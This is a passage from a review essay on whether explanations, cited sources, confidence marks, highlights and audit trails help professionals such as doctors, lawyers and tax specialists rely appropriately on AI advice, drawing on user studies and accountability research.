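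The timing of the AI's prediction mattered more. Some participants saw it immediately, while others had to make their own prediction first. Those who decided first were more likely to accept wrong advice. Their reported trust was higher when the AI gave explanations (3.34 on a five-point scale) than when it didn't (3.20). Among people who saw the prediction immediately, trust was lower with explanations (3.09) than without (3.25).

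This makes appropriate reliance harder to measure, because the rates that Schemmer and colleagues use require people to decide before they see the advice. Asking for that first decision may change the behaviour researchers want to measure, and the change isn't always in the same direction. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who recorded their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI. Professionals may hold more firmly to a diagnosis they have already made than online participants do to a guess about a student.

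### Explanations matched to trust

In most experiments, everyone in a group sees the same type of explanation throughout. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead varied the explanation according to how much each person trusted the AI at the time. They tested laypeople on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants worked first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer and confidence level. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

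Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they used its next piece of advice. They accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent at other times.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to counter both tendencies. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. For example, it might say that bronchitis was the most likely diagnosis but that another condition could explain the symptoms. Across the two tasks, reasons for the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent when trust was low, and reasons against it raised accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent when trust was high.

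Persuasion alone does not easily explain these gains. The AI was right on 71 per cent of problems, while the doctors were right on 74 per cent without it, so accepting more advice indiscriminately would not have helped them. A further experiment with laypeople and a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, also points to better judgement. When people first disagreed with the AI at moments of low or high trust, the gap between how often they accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice was 16.5 percentage points without adaptive explanations and 31.8 points with them.

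Always giving supporting reasons worked less well and reduced the doctors' accuracy. A supporting reason may help a doctor who is about to dismiss good advice, but it may also reassure one who already trusts the AI too much.

The results are promising, but only 20 doctors took part in each condition, and the researchers recruited them through an online platform. Participants who received supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision, so the extra time may have contributed. In a separate test on laypeople, a ten-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu, offers some support from professional work. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI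 recommendations critically.

A hospital would also struggle to copy the adaptive system, because doctors seldom learn the correct diagnosis within seconds and few would want to rate their trust after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's previous interactions with the AI, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. A wrong estimate could lead the software to reassure a doctor who already trusted it too much, or to give a sceptical doctor more reasons to reject good advice.

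### People who decline an explanation

Most of these experiments showed participants explanations whether they wanted them or not, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see them. The participants, who were not professional lenders, acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided who should receive real loans of $10,000. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that Chan recruited 2,512 participants online.

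In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant compared two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated low risk and the other high risk. Participants could look at the ratings and, in many versions of the experiment, ask for an explanation of them. About 80 per cent chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations when they had the option.

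Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid the loan. They were keener than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew these might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. Participants seem to have wanted to avoid learning that the profitable choice was also discriminatory.

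Participants who saw that the AI had penalised borrowers who were women or not white were more likely to override it. If a study measured decisions only by whether loans were repaid, some of these overrides might count as under-reliance. A professional lender would have good reason to disagree, because US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. An explanation can therefore show that advice is unacceptable even if the prediction behind it is accurate.

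In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and found that people still undervalued explanations. The AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

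This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the rating, participants could discount it, and if it wasn't, the certificate gave them less reason to doubt the rating. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the experiment led them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent. Supporters of interpretability say that reasons help professionals combine a tool's advice with facts it lacks. Chan's result suggests that people may need training to recognise when an explanation would help them do this.

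### Cheaper checking or verifiable answers

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers one account of why some explanations help and others don't. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking easier.

Five experiments with 731 participants tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and the explanation was a path drawn through the maze. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves, so the path made little difference to over-reliance. In a hard one, following the path was much quicker than solving the maze, and people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI. Explanations that were harder to read helped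 less. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

A simple version of the argument compares the cost of checking, *c*, with the expected loss from not checking. If *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong and *L* is the harm that an undetected error would do, it is worth checking when:

*c* < *qL*

An explanation can make an AI's output easier to check and also make people less inclined to check it. Suppose a lawyer thinks an AI summary of a contract has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that a mistake would take an hour to fix later. She should be willing to spend up to six minutes checking. If a check takes ten minutes, she will accept the summary unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to four minutes makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation is so fluent that she now sees only a 5 per cent chance of error, checking is worth only three minutes of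 her time, and she will skip it.

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people working with an AI do better than either would alone only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that influenced the answer usually doesn't let people check it. For example, a car buyer can confirm that a car has high mileage and still not know whether its price is fair. Fok and Weld think that for many tasks, no explanation would make the answer easy to verify.

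Both accounts fit the used-car experiment, in which the explanations gave participants reasons for the AI's verdict but no independent evidence of the car's value. They also fit the study by Spillner and colleagues, where the AI highlighted the facts that best matched its prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which seeing how a model worked made people less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

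The result of Jabbour's experiment with clinicians is harder to explain with the first account. Clinicians can see within seconds that a heat map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, yet the maps hardly helped them. Fok and Weld's account fits better, because a misplaced highlight gives a clinician reason to doubt the AI but doesn't tell her what is wrong with the patient. Even so, doubt should have been enough to make some clinicians rely on their own judgement instead. They may not have known what a misplaced highlight meant.

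Verifiability alone can't explain why the timing mattered in the experiments on trust, because a supporting reason is just as verifiable when a doctor trusts the AI as when she doesn't. The first account can explain part of it. A doctor with very high trust thinks an error is unlikely, so she sees little point in checking until the AI gives her a reason to think it might be wrong.

The first account explains the behavior of Chan's participants only if the drawbacks of looking at an explanation include a smaller bonus or an uneasy conscience. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory, since almost any refusal to look could then be attributed to some hidden drawback. Fok and Weld's account describes what an explanation makes possible but does not predict whether people will choose to read it.

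Verifiability seems to better predict whether an explanation can help someone spot errors, while effort and motivation help determine whether they will use it. But the most direct evidence for both accounts comes from studies using mazes, and professional tasks vary in how closely they resemble a maze. A tax adviser can follow a calculation line by line to find a mistake, but a radiologist who sees an outline around a faint shadow still has to decide whether the shadow is a nodule.

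Before paying for an explanation feature, a hospital could test whether it improves reliance or only increases it. The hospital could give its radiologists past X-rays with known outcomes, along with the software's advice, some of it wrong, and show the explanations to a randomly chosen half of the radiologists. If those who see explanations accept more correct advice and no more wrong advice, the feature is helping them judge the advice. If they accept more of both to about the same extent, it is only making the software more persuasive.

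## Whether sources, confidence marks and highlights improve reliance

When an AI solves a maze, drawing its path helps people catch errors because they can easily see whether the path crosses a wall. Few professional tasks are so simple to check, but developers try to make checking easier with annotated suggestions, meaning advice with added marks. A research tool may link its statements to sources, a diagnostic tool may add a percentage or a coloured light, and a contract-review tool may highlight the clause behind its answer. These marks can make checking quicker, but they can also make advice look as though somebody has already checked it.

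### Sources

A source lets the user check an answer against something outside the AI. If a chatbot tells a doctor that a drug is safe in pregnancy, she can open the cited guideline and look for that claim, without knowing how the model works. But references also make an answer look scholarly, even if she opens none of them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 online participants, not professionals, to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Some saw citations relevant to the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random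 citations less than answers with relevant ones.

Participants did not check most of the citations. Each appeared as a small number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10 per cent, although 83 of the 197 people shown citations checked at least once. Even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for related pages, which could easily contradict the answer.

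Participants who checked an answer's citations tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for an idea they draw from Baier, that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or the web addresses they saw may have made them doubt it. The experiment did not vary whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

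In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 online participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two rows of the table are derived from the agreement rates.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
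|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap between the two | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw no annotations preferred the wrong answers. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in many of the experiments on explanations. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed much of their protection against wrong answers.

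The conditions favoured sources because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, and every question had a definite answer that a reader could look up. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2 per cent if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5 per cent if they had no sources. They spent roughly twice as long on questions where they opened a source, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

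When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong.

### Where people look for evidence

People check evidence more when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 crowd workers to assess eight claims with help from an AI that gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage. The two documents behind each verdict opened on the same screen. About 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither. This fits an observation in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

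Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones well, but every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped. The alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which a cautious participant could choose without knowing the answer, but which a lawyer with a filing deadline can't choose as freely.

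Explanations seem to have replaced some reading. Among people who saw only the verdict and the percentage, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also saw a written explanation. The explanations did not make people reliably more likely to accept wrong verdicts, perhaps because most participants still read some of the evidence. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the documents' publishers, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. Professionals would usually know not to do this in their own field, but might do it outside their field.

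Most of the doctors NBC asked about OpenEvidence, a free medical chatbot, said they open its sources only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo. This is a reasonable way to save time for a doctor who knows the subject, since a surprise means that either she or the chatbot is probably wrong. It fails when the chatbot repeats a mistake she already believes or when she doesn't know enough to be surprised.

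The second problem may be common. A JAMA study published in October 2026 examined 271 million questions that US clinicians had put to OpenEvidence. A French-language summary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that between 35 and 88 per cent of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, some trainee general practitioners thought that the breadth of general practice and the lack of a colleague to ask made AI more useful, but also made it more tempting to accept a suggestion without cross-checking it.

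### Whether the source supports the claim

OpenEvidence's references at least seem to exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that the chatbot returned for 150 standard prompts. They confirmed no fabrications and found three attribution errors. The general-purpose models that produced many invented cases in court filings have a far worse record.

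Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support the chatbot's claims. A chatbot could recommend a dose for a child and cite a real trial of the drug in adults, and the reference would pass their audit. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, lists as a limitation that the product can make interpretive errors even when its citations are accurate. Poor references may not make doctors much less satisfied with an answer. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to difficult medical questions correlated only weakly with objective measures of citation quality.

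In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the strength of the evidence an answer cites. A doctor who sees that a recommendation depends on weak evidence has a good reason to hesitate. But the grade describes the study, and the chatbot can misread a strong study as easily as a weak one. In the child's dose example, a high grade for the adult trial would make the mistake look safer.

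Tools that search real sources may still produce better work, whatever their users do with the links. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed legal tasks using Vincent AI (which draws on legal sources), OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model) or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity by a statistically significant 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. Vincent AI did this without introducing more hallucinations.

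The result is encouraging for lawyers, though the students used 2024 products, and it does not show that citations helped them catch errors. Searching legal sources changes both what the AI writes and what the user can check, so the students might have produced equally sound work if Vincent AI had hidden its links. Testing a version without links would have separated the two effects.

### Confidence marks

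A confidence mark can tell a professional which answers to check, much as the radiologist could concentrate on bedside films once she knew her software was weak on them. This works only if low-confidence answers are wrong more often than high-confidence ones.

People respond to confidence marks even when the marks do not track accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the AI was right equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low. The certainty percentage therefore could not help participants judge whether a verdict was correct, but they used the verdict 62.6 per cent of the time when certainty was high and 46.5 per cent when it was low.

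Real models can have the same defect. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) trained a model to check statements against confidentiality agreements. They adjusted its confidence scores with a standard statistical method for matching them to its accuracy, but still found no correlation between its confidence and whether it was right.

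### A traffic light for doctors

The most direct evidence from professionals comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

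The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to give doctors realistic expectations, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation.

The light's colour depended on the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. In the team's registered plan, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was the model that had supplied the advice. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above the benchmark but below 100 per cent, and green if all three models gave 100 per cent.

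Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, much as in the team's earlier trial. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, since AI training alone had not protected doctors from planted errors in the earlier trial. The interval is wide, though, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

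The trial can't show which cue helped, because every doctor in the treatment group could see both. The benchmark figure may have made doctors warier of all ChatGPT's advice, while the traffic light may have made them doubt particular recommendations. General wariness is more useful in a trial where half the advice is wrong than in a clinic where errors are rare. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the benchmark alone, the light alone and both) could separate the effects, although the light would still depend partly on the benchmark, which sets the point at which red turns to orange.

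The 7.6-point gain is also an average over sound and altered recommendations. If all of it came from the three altered cases, doctors gained about 15 points on those. If the cues also made doctors reject some sound advice, the gain on the altered cases was even larger, but the overall benefit would be smaller in a real clinic, where sound advice is more common.

Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers created them by altering the advice, so the raters had no tendency to make the same mistakes and could detect that the advice did not fit the patient. ChatGPT's own mistakes arise from something in its training or in the case. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so GPT-5.1 may be less likely to detect them.

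The following ratings are invented, with a benchmark accuracy of 85 per cent:

| Recommendation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 94% | 97% | 96% | Orange |
| Planted error | 35% | 50% | 26% | 37% | Red |
| Error all three models share | 95% | 90% | 97% | 94% | Orange |
| Error only one model notices | 100% | 100% | 61% | 87% | Orange |

The light marks the planted error but gives the other two errors the same colour as the sound advice. In the last row, one model flagged the problem, but averaging the three ratings hides this from the doctor. Showing all three ratings would at least let her see that they differ. The trial did not test errors that ChatGPT made on its own, which are the ones doctors will meet at work.

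### Highlights

Highlights save users time searching. A lawyer with a 40-page contract can go straight to the clause that matters, and a radiologist may look again at part of an image she had passed over. But a highlight can also reassure a user who does not take that second look.

Both reactions appear in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents who reassessed mammograms with AI. When residents changed a mammogram's category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between seeing an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People do not always know why they changed their minds, so these reports are only a rough guide.

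Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested highlights on people who had studied law or administration and worked in legal roles. Participants had seven minutes to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. The model was right about nine times in ten. One group answered with the model's prediction and confidence in view, then answered again after seeing highlights of the words that had most influenced the model. A comparison group worked without highlights.

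When the model was right, participants were right 87.0 per cent of the time with highlights and 84.2 per cent without. When the model was wrong, they were right 14.8 per cent of the time with highlights and 26.9 per cent without. This large drop is uncertain because the model made so few errors that each of the last two figures probably represents fewer than 30 decisions. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that highlights did not improve decisions. The model working alone also did better than people working with it.

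A smaller follow-up helps explain why. The researchers warned participants that the model had probably made a mistake, then asked how the annotations had affected their decisions. Highlights often helped people find the relevant passage even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the model might highlight a clause that requires the recipient to return all documents and conclude that the recipient may keep no copies, when the same clause makes an exception for copies the law requires. A lawyer who sees that the model found the right clause may trust its answer without reading the clause closely enough to notice the exception.

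Highlights are even less suited to statements that an agreement does not mention, because no passage can prove that something is missing. The software still highlighted a fixed share of the words in every agreement, so readers saw highlights even in these cases.

Some of the apparent over-reliance may have come from a faulty answer key. One of the researchers re-examined 29 answers from the follow-up and changed the official answer for 11, after agreeing with the participants' reasoning. In the main experiment, some people marked wrong for accepting the model's answer may also have read the agreement correctly.

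In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared highlights with written reasons. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which mainly means crediting effort instead of ability. GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for 80 per cent of its labels to be right. Highlights marked the words GPT-4 classified as effective praise.

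| | Label only | Highlights | Written reasons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors' errors when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Online participants' errors when the AI was wrong | 75.5% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Tutors' overall accuracy | 70.3% | 70.7% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Tutors' average time per example | 5.9 seconds | 11.1 seconds | 10.3 seconds | 11.9 seconds |

Across both groups, written reasons, but not highlights, reliably increased over-reliance. Neither reliably affected accuracy, and each nearly doubled the time tutors spent. Tutors would have done better by accepting every label. Each person saw only four wrong labels per display. The tutors were also young, averaging 22, so the experiment provides little evidence about veteran teachers.

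People could judge these short examples in about six seconds, so highlights could save them almost no searching. Highlights might help more with a long contract, but participants in the legal experiment had long documents and still got no reliable benefit. Finding the right passage may have been the easier part of their work, and they still had to interpret it.

### Evidence of correctness and signs of credibility

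A mark carries information about correctness only if it appears more often on right answers than on wrong ones, or the reverse. Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

odds that the answer is right, given the mark = odds before seeing it × (share of right answers with the mark ÷ share of wrong answers with the mark)

If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If a green light appears on 60 per cent of its right answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones, a right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to get the light. This ratio of 4 raises the odds for an answer with a green light to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. If the light is equally common on right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even if the user finds the light reassuring.

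By this standard, the mere presence of citations is mostly a sign of credibility. The software that Ding and colleagues used would attach five links to an answer whether it was true or false. A grade for the cited study has a similar weakness, because it rates the study, not the AI's interpretation of it. The content of a source can help a user judge whether the answer is right, but only if the user opens the source and compares the two. Highlights show the user where to look, and in the legal experiment they often marked the right place even when the answer was wrong.

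Kim and colleagues found that self-contradictory explanations were an unplanned sign of wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. With only three such explanations, the particular questions may account for some of the difference. A contradiction is a strong warning, but because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent, a consistent explanation raises the chance that Theta is right only from 50 to about 57 per cent.

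Depending on the tool, confidence marks can be more informative than both sources and highlights, or less informative than either. A hospital can test a tool's marks on its own past cases by counting how often each colour of mark appears on right and wrong answers, provided the wrong answers are mistakes the tool made itself.

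## Whether audit trails improve reliance

An audit trail is a record of what an AI system received, did and advised, and of what the user then decided. A hospital needs such a record to test a tool's confidence marks on past cases. Professionals can read parts of it while they work, but much of it is meant for people who review it later, such as a manager, an auditor or a court.

### What a useful trail records

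This invented entry comes from a radiologist's software:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Bedside chest X-ray, 3 March, 09:14, with referral note |
| Model version | 4.2, installed 1 March |
| Sources retrieved | Written report on the patient's 2024 X-ray; hospital guideline on nodules |
| Radiologist's first reading | No nodule |
| Advice | Probable 7 mm nodule, lower right lung, confidence 71%; order a CT scan |
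| Final decision | No scan; report signed as normal at 09:21 |
| Reason for override | The outline surrounds the nipple, which casts the same shadow on the 2024 film |
| Outcome | Added in September: a CT scan for another reason showed no nodule |

The vendor had replaced the model two days earlier, so without the version number the hospital would mix up the errors of two models. The list of sources shows that the software retrieved the 2024 report but not the film, which may be why it mistook the shadow for a nodule. Recording the first reading lets the hospital measure how often the advice changed a radiologist's mind, for better or worse.

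The entry leaves out the model's written reasoning, which might not show what had actually produced the advice.

An audit trail could improve reliance if professionals read it before deciding, if they take more care because they expect a review, or if their organisation uses it to learn where the tool fails. It could also make reliance worse by making people afraid to disagree with the AI on the record.

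### Reading the trail before deciding

A tax specialist might better judge whether to trust an AI's warning about a company if she could trace it to the invoices and filings it was based on. *Understanding Provenance* (2026) describes a study in which 25 experts assessed AI predictions of tax-compliance risk. For each of five cases, they saw the chain of evidence, the weight of each item, the uncertainty of the prediction and a credibility score for each source.

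The experts rated their understanding at 3.34 on a five-point scale and their trust at 3.38. They accepted 80 per cent of confident, correct predictions and between 72 and 80 per cent of predictions when the case was borderline or the evidence was mixed. *Understanding Provenance* treats this difference as a sign of appropriate reliance.

With 25 people judging each case, 80 per cent is 20 people and 72 per cent is 18. A difference of two people is too small to support that conclusion. Caution in a borderline case is also different from rejecting a wrong prediction, since the prediction in a borderline case may be right.

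The larger problem is that every expert saw the evidence chains, so the study had no comparison group. It can show that specialists can follow such a display and don't accept everything it supports, but not what they would have done with the prediction alone. They might have been just as cautious about the borderline cases, or more so. The study's author works at Epalea, whose software accompanies the study.

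A stronger test would show the chains to a randomly chosen half of the experts and include some wrong predictions. Until someone runs one, the best guide is the research on sources and explanations, since an audit trail that someone reads before deciding serves much the same purpose. The trail should help most when the reader can open the evidence and compare it with the advice.

### Expecting a later review

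No one will ever read most entries in an audit trail, but a professional who knows that someone might read hers could check the AI more carefully. Psychologists studied this kind of accountability in simulated cockpits long before current AI tools existed.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured the overreliance that accountability was supposed to correct. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its danger zone. The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments, unlike the aid,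 were always right. They still performed better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually correct.

In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias. The team had reported similar results in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors only if they were not held accountable.

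The results for professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that the experimenters could add little, in which case an audit trail might add little for doctors or lawyers either.

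Some pilots also wrongly remembered seeing cues that would have justified their decisions. This is a good reason to record what was on the screen at the time instead of asking the user afterwards.

Reminding users that they are responsible for the final decision may not be enough. It did not help in research on AI hiring tools described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Being reminded of responsibility is different from expecting to explain a decision to someone, but nobody has shown that this difference accounts for the result.

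### Judging the process or the outcome

A reviewer who opens the radiologist's entry could ask how she reached her decision or whether she turned out to be right. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it produces more careful thinking only under certain conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and their audience must be well informed, care about accuracy and ask about the process more than the result. It also helps if people can't guess what the audience wants to hear.

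*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which people judged on their process searched for information more thoroughly and estimated probabilities better than people judged on outcomes. Judging the process is also fairer when luck plays a large part, because a radiologist can examine a film properly and still miss a cancer that nobody could have seen.

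The advantage depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which judging people on their process improved simple judgements, where each piece of information counts separately. It did not improve complex judgements, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Much professional work requires complex judgements.

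Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to workplaces. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their reviewers favoured, so they needed a defence that would satisfy anyone. Employees usually know what their reviewers favour, and may follow an approved procedure even when it is a bad one. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar effect among staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

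The effect of an audit trail therefore depends a good deal on what professionals think its reviewers want. Radiologists who believe that managers want high agreement with the software can satisfy a review by agreeing, while those who believe reviewers want to know whether they compared the flag with earlier films have a reason to make the comparison. However, none of these experiments tested an audit trail. They changed what people expected to be held accountable for, and did not compare professionals using the same AI tool with and without a stored record of their decisions.

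### Learning from overrides

A trail can also help people who never read it. If a hospital finds from the trail that radiologists override the software mostly on bedside films, and that they are usually right to do so, it can warn all its radiologists about those films or ask the vendor to fix the problem.

Hospitals have long recorded how doctors respond to warnings in prescribing software, though these mostly come from fixed rules and not from AI. Nanji and colleagues published an analysis of 157,483 such alerts in outpatient care in 2014. Prescribers had overridden 52.6 per cent of them. Reviewers then judged whether a sample of the overrides had been appropriate, with very different results for two kinds of alert:

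| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

The allergy alerts were mostly a nuisance, but most overrides of the kidney alerts were mistakes. A hospital that looked only at override rates would think both kinds of alert equally useless and might switch both off. An override shows only that the user rejected the alert. The hospital also needs the user's reason and, if possible, the patient's outcome to judge whether the override was right.

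Override logs also miss every error that the user accepted. Suppose radiologists use the software on 1,000 films and override it on 60, and the hospital later finds that the software was wrong on 40 of those. It then reviews 100 of the other 940 films and finds three errors. That suggests the radiologists accepted about 28 errors, or some 40 per cent of the software's total, none of which would appear in the override log. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three errors.

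Studying the AI errors that people accept can lead to a better tool. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers studied the AI's errors and adjusted it to give it fewer opportunities to mislead the clinicians. They could do this because they knew the right answer for every scan and had each clinician's reading with and without AI.

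Williams cites research that found systems for auditing AI and recording incidents largely absent in organisations. He also cites a 2026 survey in which 83 per cent of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. A law firm that doesn't record which drafts its lawyers corrected, and why, would have trouble measuring this, and courts have no error rates it could use instead.

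### When disagreement is on the record

A recorded override could become evidence against the person who made it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. If a patient turns out to have had a nodule, his lawyer can show that the software marked it and the radiologist dismissed it.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, had similar worries about departing from an AI's recommendations.

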